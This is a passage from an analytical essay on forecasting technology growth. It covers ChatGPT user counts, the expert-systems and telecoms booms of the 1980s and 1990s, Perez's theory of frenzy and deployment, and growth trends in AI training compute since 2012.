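This treats each interval's average rate as the rate at its midpoint. A logistic curve that passes exactly through the last three counts has a somewhat higher ceiling of 1,350 million, with k = 1.75.

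OpenAI mostly gives its figures to the nearest 100 million, which is 8% of the latest count. If the true count were 8% lower, the first method would put the ceiling at 1.12 billion users, and if it were 8% higher, at 1.52 billion. ChatGPT would have almost finished growing under the lower ceiling, but would still have several hundred million users to gain under the higher one.

The earliest data can be used to test the fit, which did not include them. Extended back to November 2023, the curve through the last three counts gives 65 million users, about a third too few. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, has a table that lists 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2024. If that was at the end of the month, the proportional growth rate was about 0.85 a year from November 2023 until then, and about 1.6 from then until March 2025.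 Changing k and L cannot reproduce that rise, because the proportional growth rate on a single logistic curve can only fall. Something about the product or its market must have changed during those months, and a fit to the later data leaves that change out.

A second test is to repeat the calculation at an earlier date. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI confirmed 1 billion weekly users. A forecaster applying the first method to the counts up to that date would have put the ceiling at 1.0 billion and concluded that ChatGPT had already reached it, but eight weeks later it had 1.2 billion users.

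Forecasts have also been too high. Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* reports that OpenAI had an internal target of 1 billion users by the end of 2025. The target was plausible in October, since growth at the rate of the previous six months would have brought ChatGPT to 990 million by New Year. But ChatGPT did not pass 900 million until February. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report by The Information that attributed the shortfall to users' dislike of GPT-5 and stronger competition.

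When people leave ChatGPT for Google's Gemini, ChatGPT's user count falls but the number of people who use AI does not. A fitted ceiling such as 1.3 billion is therefore an estimate for one product, as if Griliches had studied the sales of a single seed company. Adding up the users of rival products does not give a reliable total either, because many people use more than one and the companies count users over different periods. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that OpenAI reports weekly users while its competitors report monthly ones.

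The figures of 1 billion users reported for ChatGPT in 2026 measure different things. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app reached 1 billion monthly users in May, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. At the end of July, OpenAI announced 1 billion "active users", but that total also included users of its coding tool Codex and its workplace product, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*. OpenAI's weekly figure for ChatGPT itself came a week later. Putting these figures on one chart would repeat the mistake of joining the two Census series.

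### Free access

The jump from 1.0 to 1.2 billion users deserves some suspicion, because the previous 200 million had taken ten months to arrive. OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats on the same day it confirmed the first billion, a change announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). People who would have hit a limit and given up, or switched to a rival, could now come back every week for free. The timing does not prove that this caused the jump, because the school year began in the same weeks and OpenAI released a new flagship model in September.

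The pace did not last. An OpenAI manager gave the figure as 1.2 billion again on 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), and the company put it at more than 1.2 billion on 2 December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Growth at the rate of August and September would have brought almost 1.5 billion users by then. The December figure fits the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1.35 billion, which predicts 1.24 billion, but it also fits exponential growth at the previous year's average rate, which predicts 1.29 billion.

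The farmers Griliches studied paid for their seed, and the use of hybrids levelled off where the next farmer would not have made money from them. When a company gives its product away or sells it below cost, people also use it for things that are worth less than the product costs to supply. The number of users then levels off higher than it would at full price, and it can fall if the subsidy ends. OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026, according to PYMNTS, although any AI developer spends a large part of its money on building new models.

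Paying users are a better guide to what people would keep using. In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million business users on paid plans. By December, the two groups together had passed 100 million. Paying users rose by about 70% while weekly users rose by about a third, so the growth was not only in free use.

### Using AI and using it a lot

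A count of users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week as to someone who works with AI all day. Counts of farmers using hybrid corn had the same problem. Almost no Iowa farmer planted hybrids on all his land the first time he tried them, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids was higher than the share of land planted with them. Firms seem to be at a similar stage with AI. In the Census Bureau's detailed survey, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or accounting.

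Use per customer can keep growing long after growth in the number of customers slows. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI says that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining than at the start. (The later figure may leave out people who lost interest and quit, which would inflate it.) Software developers' use has grown much faster. Developers pay OpenAI to process text through their own programs, and OpenAI measures this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Willison's notes, OpenAI processed 200 million tokens a minute for developers in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025, a thirtyfold rise, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose eightfold. In early 2026, OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute, over twice the October figure, while weekly users had grown by about an eighth, to just over 900 million.

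Token counts overstate the growth in useful work. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, so switching to such models raises the count even if customers ask no more questions than before. But it is clear enough that useful work is growing, so a flat user count would not by itself show that demand for AI had stopped growing.

It would show even less about what AI systems can do. The Bass equation has no term for product quality. With the values used earlier, a product that never improved after launch would take more than eleven years to reach 90% of its eventual buyers, and its user numbers would rise throughout. By contrast, ChatGPT's user growth slowed to about 0.27 a year in the ten months to August 2026, while the models went on improving. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, the updated model for subscribers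 gave about 68% fewer answers with factual errors than an earlier one in OpenAI's own tests on complex financial, medical and legal questions.

Capability can still affect adoption by moving the ceiling, as better hybrids did for corn. Suppose that improvements to AI make it worth using for more people each year, so that the ceiling grows at a steady rate g. The number of users then settles at a fixed share of the moving ceiling,

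y/L = 1 − g/k

and from then on it also grows at the rate g. With k = 1.8 and g = 0.2 a year, users stay at 89% of the ceiling and their number keeps growing by about 22% a year without ever flattening. A chart of users would level off only when improvements stopped attracting new people, and that could happen while scores on difficult benchmarks were still going up.

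## Two earlier booms: expert systems and internet cables

Free and cheap AI depends partly on investors' money, and in two earlier technology booms similar funding ended abruptly. During the 1980s, governments and companies put money into expert systems, AI programs made of hand-written rules. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States because they expected a flood of internet traffic. Both booms ended with a crash among equipment suppliers. Expert systems never regained their momentum, but internet traffic kept growing fast.

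### Rules written by hand

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A program compares the rules with the facts of a case, applies one that fits, adds the result to the facts, and repeats this until no rule applies. In a system for assembling computers, one rule might be that if a customer has ordered a disk drive and no cabinet has room for it, the order needs another cabinet. Adding the cabinet may then trigger a rule about power supplies. Engineers interview specialists, turn their answers into rules and test the system on past cases; the system itself learns nothing from examples.

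The best-known expert system was XCON, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's sales staff had to choose each computer's parts from among tens of thousands. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, the company began working on the problem with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University in 1978, and XCON went online in 1981. Digital had already tried and failed to write ordinary programs for the task, according to a report from the period that Maxa Press hosts in the archive of the *Knowledge Engineering Review*. XCON was the report's leading example of work that computers could not do before.

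Time put XCON's savings at $25 million a year, without saying whether that was before or after the cost of maintaining the rules. For several years, XCON was the only commercial expert system that other companies could judge the technology by. It was a favourable case because Digital had a catalogue of every part, its engineers knew which parts fitted together, and a wrong answer showed up when someone tried to assemble the machine. A bank deciding on loans or a hospital diagnosing patients has none of these advantages to the same degree, so Digital's success was weak evidence of what they could expect.

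### What looked like take-off

Governments invested before more evidence was available. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers designed for logical reasoning. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at applications such as a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Its supporters cited the Japanese project to argue for American spending. Companies set up AI groups and bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the language American researchers used for most of their AI programs.

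This spending rose steeply, but the rise was poor evidence that expert systems worked. When one government spends because another does, total investment goes up without anyone learning anything new about the technology.

The number of adopters was more persuasive. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) devoted chapters and sections to IBM, Toyota, American Express, Du Pont, the British National Health Service and Sanwa Bank, among others. Edward Feigenbaum was one of the inventors of expert systems and had helped found companies that sold them. The book's examples came from several countries and from industries as different as steel and life insurance, which made the technology look widely applicable. But a list of adopters, like the count of first purchases in the Bass model, does not get shorter when companies stop using the technology.

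The market for Lisp machines had collapsed in 1987, the year before the book appeared. Ordinary workstations could by then run Lisp well enough and cost much less. The crash alone did not show that expert systems were failing, because their use could have grown as they moved to these cheaper machines. But DARPA also cut its support for AI in the late 1980s, many companies closed their AI groups, and the Fifth Generation project ended without producing computers that could replace ordinary ones. Years of low funding and interest followed, a period researchers call an AI winter.

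### Why more money would not have been enough

Expert systems had problems that cheaper hardware could not fix. A rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. A technician who meets an unfamiliar part can use general knowledge of how machines work, but an expert system has no such knowledge and may give an absurd answer to a question just outside its subject. Engineers call this brittleness. The remedy was to write more rules, each of which took a specialist's time.

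The rules also went out of date. Digital kept bringing out new products, and XCON was useful only if its rules covered them. A simple model shows why this limits growth. Let N be the number of rules, W the number that a team can write or revise in a year, and d the share that goes out of date each year. Then

N′ = W − d·N

and growth stops when N reaches W/d. Suppose a team can handle 1,000 rules a year and a quarter of all rules need revising every year. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The system has about 900 rules after one year and 2,500 after four, but it can never have more than 4,000, because at that size the team spends all its time on revisions. Doubling the team doubles the ceiling. In the long run the system's knowledge grows only as fast as the payroll.

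That version is optimistic because it treats each rule as independent, when changing one rule can alter when others apply. If the work of revision grows with the square of the number of rules, as c·N², the ceiling is √(W/c), and doubling the team raises it by only 41%. Digital's engineers had enough trouble of this kind that they developed a new method, RIME, to rebuild XCON so that it was easier to maintain.

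In both versions growth stops even if the budget stays constant, so a funding cut is not needed to explain why expert systems levelled off. More money would have delayed this. The systems remained in use. Digital's specialists were still extending theirs at the end of the decade, and companies still use hand-written rules where the rules are few and stable. In S-curve terms, expert systems filled a niche, which was much smaller than investors had assumed.

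### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

The telecoms boom began with an estimate that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. The estimate appeared in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues that the US Department of Commerce published in April 1998. A few pages later, the report gave the source as UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that join local networks together. UUNET and its parent company, WorldCom, sold internet capacity and stood to gain if people expected enormous growth. The news agency AP then reported the company's estimate as a government figure.

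Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^3.65, or about 12.5, each year. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), both then at AT&T Labs, collected what evidence they could find on the traffic of American internet backbones. The table compares their estimates, in terabytes (trillions of bytes) a month, with what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

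| December | Estimated traffic | Growth over the year | Traffic if it doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9-fold | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2-fold | – |
| 1995 | unknown | – | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold in two years | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1.7- to 2.7-fold | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 2-fold | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 2-fold | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2-fold | 37 million |

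By the end of 2000 the claim was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. It had a basis in fact, because traffic had grown about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the web. If traffic had only doubled in each of those years, it would have reached 65 terabytes a month instead of 1,500. After 1996 growth returned to its old rate, so on a logarithmic chart the line jumps to 23 times its earlier trend and then continues at its former slope. Readers of the Commerce report mistook this jump for a knee.

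There had been a short burst of growth in telecoms before. Coffman and Odlyzko note that the number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, then by only 25 to 30% a year. If the earlier rate had continued, Americans would have owned about 200 billion modems by 2000.

Some of the jump in internet traffic may come from a change in measurement. The figures to 1994 cover the government-funded NSFNet backbone, which published precise statistics. Commercial operators then took over, and most kept their traffic secret. Coffman and Odlyzko think other backbones carried little traffic before 1995, which would make the effect of this change small. The loss of good public data did more damage, because it came just as growth sped up and left people with no series in which to see growth slow down again.

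### How an observer could have checked the claim

Even so, one year was enough to cast doubt on it. Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, written in early 1998 with data up to the end of 1997, already concluded that traffic was back to doubling once a year. Its figures for 1997 were uncertain by more than half, but that uncertainty is much smaller than the difference between growing by a factor of 2 and by a factor of 12.5 in a year.

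Several checks required no traffic data. A table in the Commerce report showed that the number of computers connected to the internet had grown by 52% in the year to July 1997. For traffic to grow 12.5-fold, traffic per computer would have had to rise more than eightfold in that year. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* points out that John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, said in one interview that revenue from the business was about doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. UUNET had not recently lowered its prices, so if its customers had been buying ten times as much, revenue would have risen about tenfold too.

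By 2000, simple arithmetic was enough to disprove a popular version of the claim, that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. At that rate, traffic would have grown from 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 250 million terabytes a month six years later. Coffman and Odlyzko divided this among 150 million American users and got a constant flow of 5 million bits per second for each. Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth* that most users had modems that could manage 28 thousand bits per second at best.

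Executives still relied on the claim that year. Odlyzko describes a meeting with financial analysts about the third quarter of 2000. James Crowe, the head of the cable company Level 3, told them that the doubling every three or four months proved that the US supply of fibre could not meet demand.

### From a growth rate to a glut of fibre

Telecoms companies made two mistakes, according to Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*. They assumed far too high a growth rate for internet traffic, and they applied it to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only a tenth of that network's bandwidth. Voice calls and private business lines used the rest, and both grew much more slowly. His shares and growth rates can be carried forward four years:

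| Use of the network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (whole network in 1997 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Private lines and similar services | 45% | 40% | 1.73 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.60 |
| Total | 100% | – | 3.99 |

The total agrees with Odlyzko's estimate that demand grew about fourfold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same four years, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre fivefold. Engineers also raised the capacity of each fibre about a hundredfold by sending many more colours of light through it, each carrying its own stream of data. Together, these changes allowed a 500-fold increase in capacity. The figures are for the United States only (Odlyzko 2002, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*).

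A 500-fold increase in capacity was far too much for a fourfold rise in demand, but the building plans were sensible given the false growth rate they assumed. If internet traffic had grown tenfold a year, the internet alone would have needed 1,000 times the capacity of the entire 1997 network by the end of 2001.

The conclusion does not depend on Coffman and Odlyzko's exact estimate. RHK, a telecoms consulting firm, thought that internet traffic was roughly tripling each year. Using that rate in the table above, total demand would have grown about 10-fold in four years. Better equipment on existing fibres would have met that demand many times over, at least for the country as a whole.

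Some executives argued that the growth rate hardly mattered, because customers would use whatever capacity they had. In *False Hopes*, Odlyzko calls "insatiable demand for bandwidth" one of the most destructive slogans of the boom. He cites a UUNET executive who was still predicting in September 2000 that people would find clever ways to use any new capacity.

The British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States on 28 May 1998. It soon reported in a press release that afternoon traffic was using more than 80 of the 90 megabits per second. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily totals that the link had carried 275.5 gigabytes from the United States on Thursday 21 May and 343.2 two weeks later, an increase of 25%. Average utilisation fell from 59% to 37%. The old link had held back some traffic, but much less than the press release suggested.

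SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, has a longer record. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic from the United States on its transatlantic link grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165%. Over the whole period, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time and then returned to its usual growth rate.

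Some accounts give the false growth rate a smaller role in the boom. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom and bust can be understood only in light of changes in technology and regulation, which made market forecasts highly uncertain. Carbone (2006), in *Cutting the cord*, also cites changes in federal regulation, along with the demand that companies expected those changes to create. New rules can explain why so many companies entered the market at once. But the uncertainty was about the future, whereas the 100-day claim was about existing traffic and was false when people made it.

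### The crash, and the traffic after it

The bust began in 2000, when, according to Coffman and Odlyzko, investors realised how far existing and planned capacity exceeded traffic. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reports that several cable companies went bankrupt and that the survivors lost at least 90% of their peak value. According to Carbone, employment in American telecoms grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001, then began to fall. The US economy also entered a recession in March 2001.

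Businesses in general also cut their spending on information technology. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes how growth in this spending soared during the 1990s and in 2000, then plunged in 2001. He asks whether the boom came from faster technological change or from excessive optimism. In long-distance telecoms it came from both, as the capacity of a fibre rose a hundredfold and expectations of demand were too high.

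The crash mostly hit suppliers. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko notes that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising, that mobile telephony was booming, and that long-distance carriers were losing revenue mainly on voice calls while their data business grew. Traffic rose throughout the crash. Wikipedia's *Internet traffic* reproduces later estimates for US backbones from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from the middle of each range.

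| Year | Traffic (terabytes a month) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | – |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 100% |
| 2006 | 450,000–800,000 | 54% |
| 2011 | 3,400,000–4,100,000 | 43% |

Both ends of the range double exactly in 2001 and again in 2002, so the figures for those years look more like a rule of thumb than new measurements. Odlyzko's 2003 paper *Internet Traffic Growth* also estimated that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Even ignoring those two years, traffic grew by an average of 68% a year between 2000 and 2006, a period that includes the entire crash and recession.

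The growth rate did fall over the decade, which fits either an S-curve or a shift to slower exponential growth. In 2001 even Coffman and Odlyzko, who had exposed the false growth rate, saw reasonable arguments that traffic would keep doubling every year until 2010. It would then have reached about 28 million terabytes a month, roughly ten times the Minnesota estimate of 2.6 to 3.1 million for that year.

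Meanwhile the builders had far more fibre than they could sell. If capacity rose 500-fold and demand fourfold, there was 125 times as much capacity per unit of demand as in 1997. Demand would have needed seven years to catch up if it doubled every year, and eleven if it grew by 54% a year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the 1997 network was the right size and that companies put the newest equipment on every fibre. But it shows how investors could be right about the internet and still go bankrupt, since interest payments on the cable came due long before the traffic arrived. In 2002 Odlyzko advised people to think of long-distance fibre in the United States as a free resource.

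Opinions differ on how much of this fibre was useful later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that newcomers bought fibre cheaply after the crash and that it lasted for decades. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, has the impression that companies never used much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre soon became available. They sometimes pulled the new fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom, which saved the cost of digging. He asked other network specialists for hard data, so the question was still open more than twenty years later.

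### Telling the two booms apart

People at the time could have followed four kinds of measurement in each boom:

| Measurement | Expert systems | Internet and telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Rose in the early 1980s, fell in the late 1980s | Rose until 2000, then fell sharply |
| Usage | More firms adopted them before the crash; narrow uses survived it | Traffic roughly doubled every year from 1997 and kept growing after the crash |
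| Unit cost | Hardware became cheaper, but a specialist's time for each rule did not | The cost of carrying data fell before the crash and after it |
| Technical performance | Good on narrow tasks, brittle outside them, before and after | Capacity per fibre rose about a hundredfold between 1997 and 2001 |

Spending would not have helped to tell a turning point from a burst of investment, since it rose and fell in both booms. A crash among equipment makers would not have helped either, since both booms had one. Lisp machine companies failed partly because cheaper computers could do the same work, and telecoms equipment makers suffered partly because each fibre could carry so much more than before.

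Usage clearly distinguishes the two booms, but mostly in hindsight, so it is little help to an observer who needs to know in advance. Before the crashes, both the number of firms with expert systems and internet traffic were growing. Afterwards, traffic kept growing even though investment had collapsed, which means people wanted the service for its own sake.

Unit cost was the best early sign of whether the technology would keep improving. It is closely related to the gain per unit of effort, which distinguishes a new curve from a burst of investment. During the telecoms boom, a given amount of money bought far more capacity each year. For expert systems, the relevant unit cost was that of adding one more reliable rule. It did not fall, and if anything it rose as systems grew, because each new rule had to work with all the existing ones.

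Choosing the right cost to track is difficult. The scarce input for expert systems in the 1980s was specialists' time, not computing power. Someone who followed the price of running Lisp programs would have seen it drop quickly and might have concluded that expert systems were improving fast. People who built the systems were in a better position to know which input was scarce than people who invested in them.

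Falling unit costs also failed to protect investors. The advance that made data cheap to carry helped to produce the glut, so investments were failing even as the technology thrived. To judge whether spending could last, observers had to compare capacity with use, and use with revenue. JANET and SWITCH published the first comparison. For the second, Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that basic internet connections brought in less than $25 billion in the United States in 2000, while the telephone industry took in about $300 billion. Mobile phones generated only about 1,500 terabytes of traffic a month, a small fraction of the internet's, yet earned about twice as much. Rising traffic was therefore a poor guide to whether customers would ever pay for the cables.

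### Frenzy, crash and deployment

Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London, has a general explanation for why a technology's best years can come after a crash. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five revolutions, from the mechanised cotton mills of the 1770s to computers and telecommunications. Early profits in a new industry attract investors, and their gains attract more, until share prices no longer reflect what the companies earn. She calls this stage the frenzy, and it ends in a crash. In the next stage, deployment, governments regulate finance more tightly, ordinary businesses learn to use the new technology, and its benefits spread through the economy.

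Overbuilding is useful in this account. A railway or a telecoms network is worth little until it reaches most of the places that people want to connect, and the first few customers cannot pay for all of it. Perez told Transformer that bubbles bring in enough investment to complete the network "even before any of it can be used profitably". In the same article, Odlyzko describes how this happened in Britain in the 1840s, when railway companies underestimated their costs and overestimated their revenue, and their investors lost heavily. But nearly all the lines they built were used, and Britain had a better railway network than any other country.

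The internet fits her account reasonably well, since traffic kept growing and many new services appeared after the crash. The cables fit it less well if Odlyzko is right that much of the fibre never carried any data.

Critics object that Perez fitted her scheme to a handful of cases whose outcomes she already knew. All five of her revolutions succeeded because only successful technologies made the list. Expert systems had a frenzy and a crash, but no real deployment followed, so they do not count as a revolution. An investor in 1987 could not have known that they would be left off. The scheme describes what happens after a crash if the technology is revolutionary, but during a boom people disagree about whether it is.

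Perez's five cases would be a small sample even if she had chosen them at random. If only 55% of all frenzies led to deployment, all five in a random sample would still do so about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so these cases can't rule out that the pattern holds only slightly more than half the time. Her theory is also hard to prove wrong because its timing is flexible. She has treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of a single turning point.

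One part of Perez's account can be applied before a crash. She distinguishes networks that give businesses access to more customers, such as canals, railways and the telegraph, from equipment that only produces goods, such as steel plants, and she expects a lasting public benefit only from overbuilding networks. She groups AI data centres with the steel plants. By this test, fibre was worth overbuilding and Lisp machines were not, which matches what happened. But the test covers only what a crash leaves behind, not whether the technology will keep improving. The workstations that displaced Lisp machines were also production equipment, and their successors became faster and cheaper for decades.

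## The growth of training compute since 2012

In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about every 103 days. That was almost the same rate as the one falsely claimed for internet traffic twenty years earlier, but OpenAI's figure was based on estimates for actual systems. Growth soon slowed from about 11.5 times a year to 4 or 5 times. Either a surge of spending had ended, or a few unusual systems had made the trend look faster than it was.

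### What OpenAI counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers 15 systems. The earliest is AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012 that made deep learning popular. The latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. The others include image classifiers, Google's translation system and a program that played the video game Dota. OpenAI chose systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

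OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Where it could, OpenAI counted the operations a model needs for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and usually assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. The two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860, a rise of more than 300,000-fold in five years. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold rise.

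OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size hardly changes the trend. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, and an error of a factor of three at one end adds or removes 1.6 of them. The doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months, a smaller difference than the choice of systems turned out to make.

### More chips, longer runs and more money

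A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved and the length of the run. OpenAI's worked examples show which of these factors grew. The table compares AlexNet with Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. OpenAI assumed that the chips achieved one-third of their peak speed in both cases.

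| | AlexNet (2012) | Neural Architecture Search (2016) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 800 | 400-fold |
| Speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7-fold |
| Training time (days) | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1-fold |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 0.0058 | 31 | over 5,000-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for 70% of the rise, longer training for 19% and faster chips for 11%. OpenAI also attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

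A 400-fold rise is much easier from two chips than from 800. A second 400-fold rise would have required 320,000 chips by 2020. But Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that Meta used 16,384 chips to train its language model Llama 3.1 in 2024, about 20 times as many as Google used in 2016.

Since 2018 the growth has come more evenly from faster chips, more chips and longer training. For the largest models, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Together these give 3.6-fold growth a year, a little below the measured 4.2-fold growth in compute, because some of the figures are missing for some models. Longer runs cannot contribute forever, and Epoch AI expects that training for more than about nine months will not be worthwhile.

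Spending contributes to more than one of these factors, since it pays for both more chips and more time on them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49. Multiplying the two gives annual compute growth of 5.2 times, close to the page's figure of 5 for leading language models. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for the rest.

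### What a 3.4-month doubling costs

Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, each year. Dividing by the yearly improvement in performance per dollar gives the growth in cost. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, used to deliver about 1.4 times a year, according to Bergal, in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*. At that rate

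growth in cost = 11.5/1.4 = 8.2 times a year

The table starts with a run that costs $10 million, a rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero, and compares this trend with a slower one.

| Years later | Cost if compute grows 11.5 times a year | Cost if compute grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $82 million | $36 million |
| 2 | $675 million | $128 million |
| 3 | $5.5 billion | $456 million |
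| 4 | $46 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 5 | $374 billion | $5.8 billion |

Better chips would only delay the problem. Bergal estimates that performance per dollar improved by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year from 2016 to 2020. Even at a factor of 3, the faster trend would have raised the cost of the largest run almost fourfold every year.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long the trend in training compute could last. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, because Amazon's and Google's research budgets were about that size. The US government could spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. If the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, companies would reach their limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government in 4.9 to 6.0. Specialised chips that made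 computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last for at most 3.5 to 10 years.

Carey's notes contain a small error in the growth rate of cost. Compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years (Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first published). If prices fall tenfold in 12 years, cost grows by 1/0.97 − 1/12 powers of ten a year, or tenfold every 1.05 years. Carey subtracted 1/12 from 0.97 instead of from 1/0.97 and got 1.13 years. With the correct formula, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government in 4.5 to 5.5. Because cost grows so fast, the error moves the end date by only a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware. By Carey's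 estimate, only a government could have paid for the last of those years.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the same trend line using Google's cloud prices, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. The trend implied that a training run would use just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021 and cost more than $450 million. A single run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the price of computing halved every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead, and if it halved every two years, in May 2027.

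Chip supply was a limit as well as money. CSET's *AI and Compute* estimates that by December 2025 a training run on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If the world had ten times as many chips as estimated, that date would have been only one year later.

These projections show that the trend had to end, but they give only the latest possible date, and Carey described the limits as upper bounds. Lohn and Musser suspected that a slowdown had already begun, because training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when the trend implied 20,000.

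### After 2018

The trend broke while the largest runs were still affordable. Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used by the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. A system on the old trend would have used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

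Technology companies could have paid that. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for DeepMind's AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These estimates are rough and were made in different ways, but they suggest that the most expensive runs became cheaper for a time, and they give no sign that the field was running out of money. The paper suggests other possible causes, including a chip shortage, the difficulty of running very large clusters, and large models that companies kept secret.

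Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020 gives 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, close to the 5 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eightieth of what Lohn and Musser's trend line implied for that date. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a total rise of about 10,000-fold.

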